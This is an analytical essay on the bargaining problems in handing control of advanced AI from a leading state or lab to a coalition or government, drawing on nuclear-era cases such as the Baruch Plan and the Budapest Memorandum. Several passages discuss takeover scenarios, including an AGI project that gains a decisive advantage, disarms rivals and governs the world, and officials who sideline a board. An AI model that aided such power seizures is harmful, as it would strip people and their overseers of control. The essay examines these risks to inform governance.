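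Chadefaux gives historical cases in which states did trade power. Under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, the United States scrapped 15 existing ships and 11 unfinished ones to calm fears about its rapidly growing navy. The European Coal and Steel Community, founded by treaty in 1951, is closer to a handoff. France, West Germany and four neighbours placed their coal and steel industries, both essential to war, under a common High Authority, which could monitor them and impose fines. The High Authority could not physically enforce its decisions, but Chadefaux argues that its monitoring would have warned members early if one began to cheat. In both cases, though, the states kept a great deal of power. The United States still had a large navy, and the mines and steelworks stayed on each member's territory, where its government could have seized them back.

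Power must also be divisible into small enough units. Chadefaux cites a state's first nuclear weapon as a unit that is too large. A state that can give up capability only in large pieces must concede either too little to reassure the other side or so much that it now has to fear the other side. If the leading state in the example could divide control only in ways that let it enforce 30 or 80, there would be no handoff. The leading state would refuse at 30, and the rest of the world would refuse at 80, because it would be left with 20, worth 19, when it already expects 32.

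Chips and computing time can be divided very finely. Research skill can't be signed over in the same way, but Chadefaux argues that such intangible assets are less of an obstacle than they seem, because they mostly make material resources more effective. A leader can therefore still reduce its power to almost any level by giving up hardware. However, small changes in hardware may not always cause small changes in power. If there is a threshold of computing power above which AI systems can rapidly improve their successors, transferring a few data centres could move an actor across it and shift power sharply, as the river does in Fearon's example.

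Chadefaux identifies further conditions in which bargaining over power may fail:

- The same thing may provide both benefits and power. Advanced AI plainly does, so a receiving body that took less control would also give up some of the medicine, software and income it had hoped for. In this situation war can break out in his model if the rising side cares less about the future than the declining side. A receiving body whose members wanted quick returns might refuse to leave the leader enough.
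- Capability given up to reassure one party is also missing in dealings with another. If the United States gave chips to a coalition of allies, it might weaken its own position towards China, and the allies could not easily make up for that.
- Giving up power can be dangerous at home. In 1930 Japan's prime minister, Osachi Hamaguchi, was the target of an assassination attempt after he signed a further naval agreement that many right-wing politicians and army officers regarded as treason.

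### Paying a state to hold back

A second reply to the argument is that governments have persuaded others to forgo a decisive weapon, the nuclear bomb, without conquering them. President Kennedy predicted in 1963 that there might be 25 nuclear powers by the 1970s. Half a century later, only nine states were thought to have nuclear weapons, according to *Explaining Butter for Bombs Agreements* (2012), a post on the political science blog Duck of Minerva. The political scientist William Spaniel thinks this is partly because rivals buy off states that might otherwise build them. In *Do Nuclear Agreements Work?* (2019), he argues that a rival has reason to offer concessions whenever a state could plausibly go nuclear.

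In *The Theory of Butter-for-Bombs Agreements*, Spaniel (2019) models this as repeated bargaining in which a state chooses whether to pay for a power shift. In an invented example, two states divide 100 a year. The first gets 30 now and would get 50 with nuclear weapons, which cost 100 to build. With a discount factor of *d* = 0.9, a yearly sum that continues forever is worth ten times its annual amount today, so building is worth 500 − 100 = 400. A concession that raises the first state's share from 30 to 40 a year is also worth 400, so the state can accept it instead of building. The rival then keeps 60 a year instead of the 50 it would get if the first state built the weapons.

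This deal needs no court to enforce it, because the rival knows that the first state can build the weapons if the concessions stop. But the rival doesn't have to concede anything if the weapons cost more than 200 in the example, because the first state would not build them anyway. The same holds if the rival can credibly threaten to attack before the weapons are ready. Game Theory 101's *Bargaining over Proliferation*, Spaniel's short account of the argument, makes the concession depend on a credible threat to build.

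So a state that is paid not to build must keep the option to build. If it expects to lose that option soon, for instance because its rival will be able to bomb the building site, it has reason to build while it still can. A leader that completes a handoff gives up this option at the outset. If restarting its programme would be too expensive, or if the receiving body could stop it by force, that body has no need to pay the leader for holding back.

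The receiving body in a handoff gets the advanced AI itself, whereas a rival that buys off a nuclear programme avoids a threat but gets no bomb. A former leader that resumed work would face a competitor using the systems it had given away, so its threat to resume would carry less weight than a would-be nuclear state's threat to build.

### Partial and complete transfers

How much a transfer weakens the leader therefore depends heavily on whether the leader can resume frontier work. A transfer is partial if the leader could resume at a bearable loss, and complete if it could not. Suppose the leading state could resume at a loss of *k* and would then be back where it started, with control worth 48. The least a receiving body can give it without prompting it to resume is (48 − *k*)/0.95.

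| Cost of resuming (*k*) | What resuming is worth | Enforceable share |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 48 | 50.5 |
| 5 | 43 | 45.3 |
| 10 | 38 | 40 |
| 19.5 | 28.5 | 30 |
| 48 or more | 0 | 0 |

The option to resume almost solves the leader's problem when *k*, the cost of resuming, is small. However, a receiving body that bargains hard can always withhold an amount equal to *k*. An up-front payment worth *k* would make up for this loss, since the leader could keep it whatever the body did later. The others could manage a payment of 5 far more easily than one of 19.5.

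These figures make the option look better than it is, for two reasons. They leave out the competition that the former leader would face from the receiving body, and they treat *k* as fixed. In practice, the leader's remaining chips would age, its researchers would take other jobs, and any models it kept would fall behind, so a partial transfer can become complete through neglect. If *k* rose from 5 to 19.5 over a few years, the leader's enforceable share would drop from about 45 to 30 even if no one broke the agreement.

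An actor's ability to take back control also depends on the type of handoff. A laboratory that gives control to its own government usually cannot take it back, because the government can ban it by law from starting again. A leading state that joins a coalition could take back much of what it gave if it kept data centres on its territory, a trained workforce and a protected copy of the weights. If it moved its chips abroad and destroyed its copies, it would have to rebuild against an established competitor. An agreement to pause training best preserves the leader's ability to reverse course, because everyone keeps what they have.

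Nuclear history gives some support to the idea that states more readily give up what they could get back. The Rising Powers Initiative, a research project at George Washington University, summarised a statistical study of states that started, completed or abandoned nuclear weapons programmes. States with nuclear latency, meaning the technical ability to build a weapon, were more likely to abandon a programme, which the study attributes to the greater ease of restarting it later. But they were also more likely to start one and to acquire weapons. A leader able to regain control easily might likewise be quicker to sign a handoff and quicker to leave it, and the other members would know this.

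They would therefore want it to be harder for the leader to resume, and the leader might gain by agreeing. According to the abstract of Spaniel's Stanford FSI talk, *Bargaining Over the Bomb*, a rising state sometimes benefits from making its own nuclear option more costly, and raising the cost of building often leaves both sides better off. A leading state might, for example, keep its chips but accept inspections and seals that would make restarting slow and easy to notice. Each such step would still reduce what it could enforce, so it would want something in return that the receiving body could not later take away.

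## Why the receiving body cannot guarantee its promises

In return for handing over control of advanced AI systems, a leading state or company would want a share of the income and computing time that the systems produce, and a promise that nobody would use them to coerce it. Its officials, executives and shareholders would want protection from prosecution and from the seizure of whatever they still own. It would also want a say in which systems the receiving body builds next. The founders of that body could sincerely promise all of this in a charter, but other people will be interpreting the charter in ten years, and by then the leader may be unable to enforce it.

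### How each promise could fail

Suppose the United States gives control to a coalition in return for 30% of the coalition's net revenue from AI. A majority on the governing board could reduce the payment by deciding that safety research or aid to poor countries counts as a cost. If revenue is 100 and costs rise from 10 to 50, the payment falls from 27 to 15, although the United States still receives 30% of net revenue. A more detailed charter would help a little, but nobody can foresee what advanced AI will make possible or what will need paying for. The members therefore need some power to amend the charter, and they could use it to reduce the payment openly.

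The receiving body's promise not to coerce the leader depends on who governs its member states. Patell and Guest's worry that a leader's intentions may change applies to the receiving body too. Suppose each election in a large member state has a 10% chance of producing a government that wants to abandon the promise. Over five elections, or roughly twenty years, the chance of at least one such government is 41%. The other members may be able to outvote it, so a body with many members is safer as long as they don't all change in the same direction. Forethought favours a coalition of democracies partly for this reason. It cites a survey of 24 countries in which 64% of people thought rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good way to govern, compared with 31% in the countries most likely to join a multilateral AI project.

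The receiving body can offer only weak protection from prosecution and expropriation because the courts and prosecutors belong to the member states. A parliament can repeal an amnesty passed by the previous one. The receiving body's officials are also a danger, because they would run the systems every day and decide what to tell the board. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) gives the example of a private company whose chief executive outwits the board, colludes with it, or ignores it once the company has AGI. The director of an international project could do the same if the systems obeyed the director's staff.

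A say in future systems is worth little if one member captures the body. The state that hosts the data centres could send in soldiers, or a member could gradually fill the technical posts with its own people. Forethought warns that if votes followed population, a country could also seize power by creating huge numbers of digital citizens, or by raising children from artificial wombs with robot carers. It therefore recommends fixed voting weights, but concedes that these could become very disproportionate over time. Members with growing populations would then have a fair-sounding reason to demand a new charter.

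A leader wronged in any of these ways could go to court. But if a state ignores a judgment of the International Court of Justice, the other party has to ask the UN Security Council to enforce it, and any of the five permanent members can block enforcement.

### When nobody outside can enforce the charter

All of these failures would be worse if the receiving body had the world's only superintelligent systems. Forethought argues that the first project to build AGI might then become a world government in practice, without anyone planning it.

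Somebody has to decide what the AI systems should do when their instructions are unclear, and whether to change those instructions. The obvious choice is the project's governing board, which would then control both the current systems and any that they help to build. If AI improved fast enough to become superintelligent, the project could gain a decisive strategic advantage. Forethought suggests that the project might automate more than 99% of the economy, build an army very quickly, disarm the other military powers without bloodshed and stop anyone else from developing a rival system. Whether it then gave power back would be "the project's choice".

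A former leader would be in the same position as everyone else. It would receive its 30% only for as long as the board wanted to send it. Whatever the charter said, almost none of the bargain could be enforced, because no embargo, lawsuit or threat of war could affect the board's decision.

Forethought presents this as one possibility among several, in a short note that it calls work in progress. How likely it is depends on how fast AI improves, how long the rapid progress lasts, and how far the project can manage without outside suppliers. A private company is the least likely to end up governing the world, because its own government can take it over first. If a single state ran the project, other countries could threaten war or withhold components for making chips until they got access to the model weights. A coalition would be harder to restrain because it would have more military power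 and fewer outside adversaries, and it might contain the entire chip supply chain. Adding members therefore makes capture by any one of them less likely, but leaves fewer outsiders who might enforce the charter.

Forethought also wants the first arrangement to be temporary, with a binding agreement to renegotiate it after some years, as the members of the satellite organisation Intelsat did. By then people would know much more about how to govern such a body, and could use AI to help. But a fixed date for renegotiation would alarm a leader that has given up control, because by then the body might be at its strongest and the leader at its weakest.

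If the leader keeps running the project, its partners have to trust it, rather than the other way around. Under the plan outlined in Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026), the United States would make the day-to-day decisions and other countries would have influence over only a few, so the United States would give up little.

### Ukraine and the Budapest Memorandum

Governments have given up powerful weapons in return for promises before. When the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, Ukraine was left with a large part of the Soviet nuclear arsenal. The United States brokered terms under which Ukraine agreed to send 1,900 warheads to Russia for disassembly, according to Brookings' *The Budapest Memorandum and U.S. Obligations*. Many Ukrainians thought the most important thing they got in return was the security assurances that the United States, Britain and Russia signed in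 Budapest on 5 December 1994.

In the *Memorandum on security assurances in connection with Ukraine’s accession to the Treaty* (1994), the three powers promised to respect Ukraine's independence and existing borders, not to threaten or use force against it, and not to use economic pressure to subordinate it to their own interests. They also promised not to use nuclear weapons against it except in a few defined cases, and to go to the Security Council if it became the victim of nuclear aggression. The signatories agreed to consult each other if questions arose about these commitments. The memorandum sets no penalty for breaking them.

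According to the Belfer Center's *Budapest Memorandum at 25*, James Timbie, then an adviser at the US State Department, recalled that Ukraine's leaders pushed hard for binding guarantees and that the United States would not give them. Mariana Budjeryn, who has written a history of the disarmament, told Giacomo for *When Ukraine Traded Nuclear Weapons for Security Assurances* (2022) that negotiators had practically copied the memorandum's clauses from earlier agreements such as the UN Charter, and only the consultation mechanism was new.

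On 4 March 2014, while Russian troops were taking over Crimea, a Ukrainian peninsula, Vladimir Putin told journalists that Russia was not considering annexing it, according to the Kremlin's *Vladimir Putin answered journalists’ questions on the situation in Ukraine* (2014). Euromaidan Press' *Key issues of Putin’s Press Conference on Tuesday, March 4* (2014) reported his argument for ignoring the Budapest Memorandum. He said that if Ukraine had just had a revolution, it was a new state, and Russia had signed no binding agreements with it.

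The next day the American and British foreign ministers met in Paris for the promised consultations. Budjeryn told Giacomo that Sergey Lavrov, the Russian foreign minister, was in the city but did not attend. Russia also vetoed a Security Council resolution on Crimea. On 18 March Putin signed a treaty annexing the peninsula, while signalling that Russia would not break up Ukraine any further (Medetsky, 2014, *Putin, Showing Resolve, Signs Crimean Treaty*). Russian military action fuelled a war in eastern Ukraine that had killed 13,000 people by early 2020, according to the Belfer Center. In February 2022 Russia launched a full-scale invasion, which Just Security, an online law and policy journal, considers its most dramatic violation of the memorandum.

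Several of the failures that a leader in AI might fear happened together in this case. Boris Yeltsin signed the promise, and his successor, Vladimir Putin, reinterpreted it to suit himself and broke it. The Security Council could not act because Russia had a veto.

Ukraine could not have fired the warheads it gave up, however, because Moscow kept operational control of them, so it is misleading to say that Ukraine traded a working deterrent for written assurances. The Belfer Center thinks that Ukraine could have developed the missing parts of a weapons programme fairly quickly, and Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine's nukeless fate* (2023) cites Western analysts who estimated that gaining full control would take 12 to 18 months. But the long-range missiles were poorly suited to deterring Russia. Budjeryn pointed out to Giacomo that they had ranges of 10,000 kilometres or more, and so could not threaten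 most of the Russian targets that mattered to Ukraine.

Trying to take control would also have been dangerous. Ukraine would have lost badly needed Western loans, and Russia might have sabotaged the effort or invaded. Ukraine's no-deal value was therefore low, and even a doubtful promise could be better than nothing. Budjeryn still thinks disarming was right. At the conference that the Belfer Center described, Rose Gottemoeller, a former deputy secretary general of NATO, said the memorandum had given Ukraine two decades of peaceful development.

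Belarus and Kazakhstan accepted the same bargain as Ukraine on the same day, as Hoffman points out in *Assurances Are Not Guarantees*. Russia has not annexed territory from either. The wording was the same in all three cases, so it cannot explain the difference, which most likely lies in what Russia wanted from each country and thought it could get.

### Libya, as seen from North Korea

Libya renounced its nuclear and chemical weapons programmes on 19 December 2003. American officials had offered to lift sanctions in exchange. According to the Arms Control Association's *Chronology of Libya's Disarmament and Relations with the United States*, the United States ended its travel ban in February 2004, allowed most trade in April and removed most of the remaining sanctions in September. In February 2004, Muammar Gaddafi, the Libyan leader, told other governments that nuclear weapons made states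 less secure.

In February 2011, protests in Libya turned into a civil war, and the United States and its European allies intervened with air strikes. By October, Gaddafi was dead and his 42-year rule was over (Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, *Without Qaddafi, Without Nukes*, 2011).

Months earlier, on 22 March, a North Korean foreign ministry spokesman had said that the Americans coaxed Libya into disarming with sweet words such as "guarantee of security", in the version printed in Workers World's *Koreans say Libya proves need for strong defense*. PRI (2011) quoted another translation, in which he called the disarmament "an invasion tactic". The ministry said that the air raids on Libya justified North Korea's policy of putting its military first. Mark Toner, a State Department spokesman, replied that the strikes had "absolutely no connection" with Libya's decision to disarm,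 according to *U.S. dismisses N. Korea's claim Libya's nuke abandonment led to bombings* (Hwang, 2011).

Toner may have been right about the motive. The strikes came more than seven years after the deal, in response to a war that nobody foresaw. But the North Koreans cared about whether Libya could have deterred the strikes, whatever prompted them. A leader in AI could suffer in the same way even if the receiving body kept every written promise. A charter can't cover every future dispute, and in those it leaves out, the leader could rely only on its remaining strength.

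Libya may not have given up much. It had ordered 10,000 advanced centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, and received two in 2000. International inspectors found no evidence that it had begun to build a weapon. But other governments may act on the simple version of the story. 38 North's *Libyan Lessons for North Korea* (2011) predicted that anyone in the North Korean elite who favoured disarmament would now keep quiet.

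### Investments that cannot leave

Companies have faced a similar problem with foreign governments. In *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971), the economist Raymond Vernon described what scholars call the obsolescing bargain. A mining company can choose where to invest, so a government offers it low taxes and other generous terms to attract it. Once the company has dug the mine, it can't move it. Local people also learn the business, so the government needs the company less. The government can then raise taxes, add conditions or take over the mine.

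The theory fitted the wave of nationalisations in the early 1970s, but did much worse in later tests. *From the Obsolescing Bargain to the Political Bargaining Model* (Eden, Lenway and Schuler, 2004) reviews case studies in which most bargains held. Even in mining, the outcome depended heavily on what the company could do in response. When Chile nationalised its copper industry in 1971, the American company Kennecott obtained nearly full compensation because it had built alliances inside and outside the country. Its competitor Anaconda had no allies within Chile and got nothing.

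Manufacturers were safer still, because a carmaker or electronics company could keep supplying new technology that the host government wanted and couldn't easily copy. Eden and colleagues cite a study of foreign carmakers in Mexico, where the government was strongest when the companies were asking to be let in. The companies' bargaining power then grew as local suppliers came to depend on them and the government hoped for further technology.

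An AI laboratory resembles both the mine and the carmaker. Its data centres and finished models are like the mine, because the receiving body can keep using them without the laboratory's help. Its research staff are more like the carmaker's engineers. If most of the value lies in the next model, and only those staff can build it, the receiving body has a reason to treat them well.

### How far these cases apply to a strong leader

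Ukraine and Libya were weak states dealing with much stronger ones, whereas the leader in AI might be the United States. The United States could refuse a bad offer without risking invasion or bankruptcy. In 1994 it refused to give Ukraine a binding guarantee, and it would be unlikely to surrender its most valuable technology for a promise as weak as the one it gave. After a handoff it would still have its nuclear weapons, its armed forces and a very large economy. A laboratory that gave control to its own government would be in a weaker position, about as exposed as Anaconda was in Chile.

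In another respect the cases understate the danger. Ukraine gave up warheads it could not fire and Libya gave up a programme that was far from producing a bomb, so neither lost much usable power. A leader in AI would give up working systems that it already relies on. Ukraine's warheads also went to Russia to be dismantled, whereas the receiving body would use the leader's systems. Strength before the handoff therefore helps the leader get a better promise, but enforcing that promise depends on the strength the leader has left afterwards.

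### When the body would still need its former leader

International organisations keep many of their promises to powerful members, usually because they need something from those members. The United Nations relies on American money, has its headquarters in New York and can't amend its Charter without the consent of all five permanent members of the Security Council. But needing a member's money may not be enough. In 2011 the members of UNESCO, the UN's cultural agency, admitted Palestine even though they knew American law would then cut off more than a fifth of the agency's budget.

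A simple model shows how much a continuing need can support. Suppose the former leader supplies something worth *g* to the receiving body each year, and the body has promised to pay it *t* each year in return. The body could accept this year's contribution, refuse to pay and lose the leader's help from then on. It would save *t* now but lose *g* − *t* in every later year. With *d* again as today's value of next year's benefit, it does better to keep its promise if

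*t* ≤ *d* × *g*.

If *d* = 0.9 and the leader's continuing contribution is worth 10 a year, the leader can rely on up to 9 a year. The value of what it gave up at the start doesn't affect this limit, so a leader that supplies nothing after the transfer can rely on nothing, however valuable the transfer was.

The limit falls if the body may learn to manage without the leader's help. If there is a 20% chance of that each year, the leader can rely on only 0.9 × 0.8 × 10 = 7.2. If both sides know when the body will stop needing help, the arrangement fails entirely. In the last year it needs help, the body has no reason to keep its promise once it has the leader's contribution, so the leader won't contribute. The same reasoning then applies to the year before, and so on back to the first year, so the leader never contributes.

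A receiving body would probably need its former leader for several years after an early handoff. The data centres might stand on the leader's territory and run on its electricity. The leader's companies might make or design the chips, and its researchers might be the only people able to build the next model. The body would also need the leader's police and courts to stop anyone in that country from starting a rival project. This dependence helps the leader only if it can withhold what it supplies. Researchers can refuse to work, but a data centre keeps running if the body's guards control the building.

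Better AI would erode most of these needs. The body would no longer need the leader's scientists once its systems could do the research, or the leader's factories once it could design and make its own chips. In the future that Forethought describes, with almost the whole economy automated and a new army under the project's command, *g* would be close to zero. The leader would know this when it signed. If it expected such a future within a few years, even a body that badly needed its help today could not reassure it for long.

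## Why the leader wants to wait and the others want to move first

If a receiving body will keep its promises only while it needs the leader, the leader has good reason to secure its position before handing anything over. A leading state would want fixed votes on the governing board, guaranteed computing power, income that has already started, and protection from attack. These take time to arrange, and the leader loses little by waiting because it keeps its AI in the meantime.

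The laggards want the transfer soon, while they can still refuse a bad offer, obstruct the leader's work or hope to catch up. If they spend three years helping the leader build its protections, the leader may get so far ahead that it decides to keep both the protections and the AI. So each side wants the other to go first, even if both act in good faith.

### How the terms change as the lead grows

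The table compares three moments in a contest between a leading state and its rivals.

| | Small lead | Growing lead | Decisive lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| The leader can threaten | A race it might lose | A race it will probably win, and tighter limits on chips | To impose its terms |
| The leader can offer | A modest head start | Systems the laggards could not build for years | Whatever it chooses to give |
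| The leader can enforce, after a handoff | Most of a fair share, since it gave up little | About the same, though it gave up much more | Almost nothing, if the receiving body now has the decisive lead |
| The laggards can threaten | To catch up, or to stay out | Sabotage or war, while these might still work | Nothing that would change the outcome |
| The laggards can offer | An end to a close race | An end to the risk of attack | Goodwill |
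| The laggards can enforce | Many of the leader's promises, because they could soon match it | Less each year | Nothing |

Some invented figures show how a deal can become impossible. As in the earlier example, the risk of a catastrophe that leaves everyone with nothing is 20% if the leader keeps control and 5% after a handoff. If there is no catastrophe, a leader that keeps control gets 55 out of 100 with a small lead and 70 with a growing one. With the small lead, the leader would accept a handoff that gives it at least 46, and the others would accept one that gives it up to 62. With the growing lead, the range is 59 to 75.

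Both sides would gain from a deal at either moment. But suppose that after a handoff, whenever it happened, the leader could enforce only 50, because it would be relying on its armed forces and economy rather than on the AI it had given away. In that case, the leader could accept a deal while its lead was small, but not later.

Waiting can still make sense for the leader if it uses the time to develop new protections. If these raised its enforceable share from 50 to 60, a deal would be possible even with the growing lead. But the laggards can't be sure the leader is waiting for this reason, and their own no-deal value falls from 36 to 24 while they wait.

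A decisive lead removes most of the leader's reason to make a deal. Suppose the leader would now get 95 by keeping control and the others would get 5. If the danger came mainly from haste, a leader with no close rival can slow down and adopt the receiving body's safeguards by itself. The risk is then 5% with or without a handoff, so the leader would accept no less than 95, the others would accept no less than 5, and there is no gain left to divide. The leader might still hand over control on principle. It would also have some reason to make a deal if its systems were dangerous even without a race and outsiders could help make them safer.

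### The offer of 1946

In 1946, the United States was the only country with atomic bombs. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) describes a rare moment when influential people in the leading state seriously considered giving up such a monopoly.

The order of the steps mattered from the beginning. In November 1945 Vannevar Bush, who had directed American scientific research during the war, proposed that countries first share basic science, then accept inspections and gradually exchange more sensitive knowledge. The United States would convert its bombs to peaceful uses only at the end. The next month the secretary of state, James Byrnes, omitted key passages about these stages from a proposal he presented in Moscow. President Truman was upset, and Byrnes had to put them back.

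A committee led by Dean Acheson, a senior State Department official, and David Lilienthal, a former head of the Tennessee Valley Authority, produced a much more detailed plan in March 1946. The physicist Robert Oppenheimer and other consultants did most of the work. They thought inspection alone would not be enough and proposed that a UN body, the Atomic Development Authority, own the world's uranium and run every activity that could lead to a bomb. Any such activity outside the Authority would then be a clear warning sign.

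The consultants also planned for the possibility that the Authority would fail. They wanted its plants spread among several countries so that no single country would be left with all of them if the arrangement collapsed. In bargaining theory terms, this would have protected each member's no-deal value. The United States would hand over its materials and plants in phases and its bombs last, but the consultants set no date for it to stop making bombs. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, their plan relied more on openness and American-Soviet cooperation than on immediate punishment.

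Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier whom Congress trusted, to present the American proposal. Baruch said he would not be a "messenger boy" for the Acheson-Lilienthal report, and he changed it substantially. His version returned mining and refining to private industry and demanded swift punishment for violators, which could include atomic attack. He also wanted to stop permanent members of the Security Council from using their veto to protect a violator.

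*The Baruch Plan* (1946), a speech Bernard Baruch gave to the UN Atomic Energy Commission on 14 June 1946, set out the American conditions. The United States would stop making bombs, dispose of those it had and give the proposed international authority full information on how to produce atomic energy, but only after a control system was working and punishments were in place. Baruch said that a country giving up a winning weapon needed "more than words to reassure it". He said it also needed a guarantee against other weapons, and perhaps against war itself. No international body could have guaranteed that there would be no war.

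Baruch also saw that the transfer itself would make the United States less safe. He thought another country might need several years to build a bomb from nothing. But once the Authority had plants around the world and the basic knowledge had spread, a government that seized a plant might have a bomb within 12 months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret. The American lead would shrink during the handoff, which is why he put the punishments first.

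### What the Soviet Union would have had to do first

The Authority's early tasks included a survey of the world's uranium and thorium. The Soviet Union would have had to reveal its resources while the United States gave up very little. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a "hidden U.S. veto", because the Americans could have taken the information and then stopped the process. Henry Wallace, Truman's secretary of commerce, made the same criticism at the time. He said the Soviet Union had only two cards to play, American ignorance of its scientific progress and of its uranium supplies, and that the United States was asking to see both before deciding whether to continue the game.

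The survey could also have helped the United States to attack. American planners struggled to choose targets in the Soviet Union because they knew so little about it, and several American generals favoured a preventive war. In 1949 the military analyst George Eliot called for an ultimatum requiring Moscow to accept the Baruch Plan or have its atomic facilities bombed. A Soviet government that opened its sites to inspectors would have given up secrecy, one of its best defences, in return for only an American promise.

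The Soviet Union didn't trust the body that would receive control either, since the United States and its allies dominated the UN. Dmitrii Skobeltsyn, a physicist who advised the Soviet delegation, thought that any controlling organisation would probably be American in practice.

Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, proposed the opposite order on 19 June. Governments would first outlaw atomic weapons and destroy all stocks within three months. By the six-month mark, they would also have to pass laws punishing violations, according to the press report *Russian Views on Atomic Energy*. Each state would punish its own violators, and the Security Council veto would stay. The United States would have lost its bombs before anyone could check whether the Soviet Union was building some. In August Gromyko told the Commission that the Americans exaggerated the value of inspection and that only cooperation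 among nations could guarantee control (*Atomic Energy Control*).

Much of the public argument was about the veto. Time's *Faces to the Sun* reported that delegates privately thought Baruch's clause "unrealistic". Zaidi and Dafoe consider the veto strategically unimportant, as Acheson and Wallace did, because if a great power broke the treaty, the others could only threaten war, with or without a vote. Removing the veto would have done little to make either side's promises more credible, and the order in which each side gave up its advantages mattered far more.

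According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, neither side changed its position in the six months after Baruch's speech. Soviet documents show a small shift in November, when Stalin approved a proposal for permanent international control with its own inspection bodies, according to the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*. But these bodies would have been part of the Security Council system, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

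At the end of December 1946, ten members of the Commission voted for a report containing Baruch's proposals, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The Soviet Union could block the plan in the Security Council, so it never took effect. *The Baruch Plan* (Wu, 1972) recounts that the Commission's talks continued on and off until November 1949. By then the Soviet Union had tested its own atomic bomb.

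### Whether either side wanted agreement

Many historians doubt that better terms would have saved the plan. Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, ten months before Baruch spoke. Gromyko wrote forty years later that he was certain "Stalin would not have given up the creation of his own atomic bomb". On the American side, the historian Shane Maddock argues that Baruch designed his plan as propaganda. Zaidi and Dafoe don't go that far, but they conclude that by the middle of 1946 the American administration had lost whatever hope it had and was negotiating for propaganda. They think any of several causes would have been enough to prevent agreement, including rivalry in Europe, Soviet hostility to foreign inspectors and the American military's reliance on the bomb.

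The case is therefore weak evidence that the order of steps alone can destroy a deal that both sides want. But bad faith is hard to distinguish from a commitment problem here. Gromyko added that Stalin knew Truman would not give up atomic weapons either. A government that expects the other side to keep its bombs has good reason to build some and use the talks for propaganda, even if it would prefer a world without them. The documents can show that Stalin didn't pursue an agreement, but not what he would have done if he had believed the American promise.

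The two sides could also have found a fair order of steps more easily if they had been closer in strength. Zaidi and Dafoe list equality in both nuclear and conventional forces among the few changes that might have made control possible, because each side could then have given up the same things at the same time. Because one side had bombs and the other had secrets, nobody could say how much of each would make a fair exchange. Negotiators over AI might face the same difficulty if they tried to exchange model weights for access to a rival's laboratories.

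### Binding oneself while strong

In *After Victory* (2001), the political scientist G. John Ikenberry gives a reason why a leader might prefer to move early. He examines what the winners of major wars did with their sudden advantage in 1815, 1919 and 1945. A victorious state can expect its advantage to shrink as other countries recover. It can use that advantage to make immediate demands, or it can accept limits on its own power in return for rules that will still favour it when it is weaker. Other states agree because the rules protect them from domination. The new institutions are hard to replace once governments and businesses have adapted to them, so they can outlast the balance of power that produced them. His most developed example is the system of alliances and economic organisations that the United States built after 1945.

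The argument depends heavily on the leader expecting to decline. Suppose a leading state can get 70 this year without a deal, but expects to get only 50 in every later year. If next year's benefit is worth 0.9 today, a permanent annual share of

0.1 × 70 + 0.9 × 50 = 52

is as good to it as no deal. It would gladly accept 60. If it expects its share to rise to 90 instead, it needs 0.1 × 70 + 0.9 × 90 = 88. Its strength today is the same in both cases, but its price depends almost entirely on its forecast. Rivals who believed that forecast might even agree to 88, since they would expect to be left with 10 a year otherwise. But a leader that had handed over control would then have to be able to enforce a share of 88, which is far harder than enforcing 52.

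Disagreements within the American government in the 1940s fit Ikenberry's argument quite well. In September 1944 Bush and his colleague James Conant advised that other countries could catch up within four years, and recommended sharing scientific information and creating an international inspection system. General Leslie Groves, who ran the atomic bomb project, thought the Soviet Union lacked the industry and the high-grade uranium to catch up soon, and he opposed international control. Zaidi and Dafoe also note that Byrnes and Henry Stimson, the wartime secretary of war, became more willing or less willing to cooperate depending partly on how American work on the bomb was going. These are only a handful of people, though, and Groves also opposed international control because he didn't think anyone could safely give up the bomb until war itself had been outlawed.

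Groves was wrong about the lead. American planners assumed in one war plan that the monopoly would probably last until 1956, but the Soviet Union tested its bomb in August 1949. The lead was never decisive either, since the United States had only 13 bombs at the end of 1947 and could not have defended western Europe against a Soviet invasion. A leader that puts off a deal because it expects better terms later may lose its advantage while it waits.

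An AI leader could make this mistake too, but it would have more reason to expect its lead to grow. A small lead in AI may compound, while a state that wins a war usually sees its rivals recover. An AI leader that expected better terms every year would have no reason to hurry under Ikenberry's argument. The argument applies better to a leader that expects rivals to copy its methods, steal its weights or overcome their chip shortage. Even then, a handoff would require more than the bargains Ikenberry describes, because the United States accepted rules and gave its allies a voice after 1945 but kept its army, factories and bombs.

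### Agreeing before anyone knows who will lead

The conflict over timing would be much milder if the parties agreed on terms before they knew which of them would be ahead. Suppose two states are equally likely to win a decisive lead. Without an agreement, the winner gets 90 out of 100 and the loser gets 10, but the race carries a 20% risk of a catastrophe that leaves both with nothing. Each state's expected payoff is then 0.8 × 50 = 40. If they agree to share equally and this reduces the risk to 5%, each expects 47.5. Both should therefore sign while neither knows which of them will win.

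The objection is that the agreement must still hold once the states know which of them has won. Once one state has a decisive lead and the dangerous period is over, it can keep 50 by honouring the agreement or take 90 by breaking it. If the loser can still impose a loss of 15 on it, breaking the agreement is worth 75, so the winner breaks it. Both states can foresee this, so the agreement to split equally is worthless from the start.

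The states could instead agree that the winner gets 75 and the loser 25. The winner would then have no reason to break the agreement, and each state would still expect 47.5 in advance if the risk stayed at 5%. But unlike an equal split, this one gives them a reason to race, because the winner gets 50 more than the loser. They may hurry again, and the risk may not fall as far as they hoped. If the loser cannot punish the winner, only a 90–10 split will hold, which is what they would have had without an agreement.

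Past agreements of this kind have held best when breaking them offered little gain. In the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, governments promised not to claim territory on the Moon. The United States landed there two years later and claimed none, but owning territory there would have brought it few benefits. The deep seabed looked more profitable. In 1970 the UN General Assembly declared it the common heritage of mankind, with no votes against. By 1982 it was clear that companies from a few rich countries were best placed to mine it. The Reagan administration refused to sign the resulting treaty, partly because those companies would have had to share their technology. Governments removed that requirement in 1994 and most industrial countries joined, but the United States did not.

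AI companies can also make promises in advance. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with another safety-conscious project and start assisting it if that project came close to building AGI first, for example if it had a better-than-even chance of success within two years. But this promise applies only if OpenAI falls behind, and it does not oblige the winning company to hand over control.

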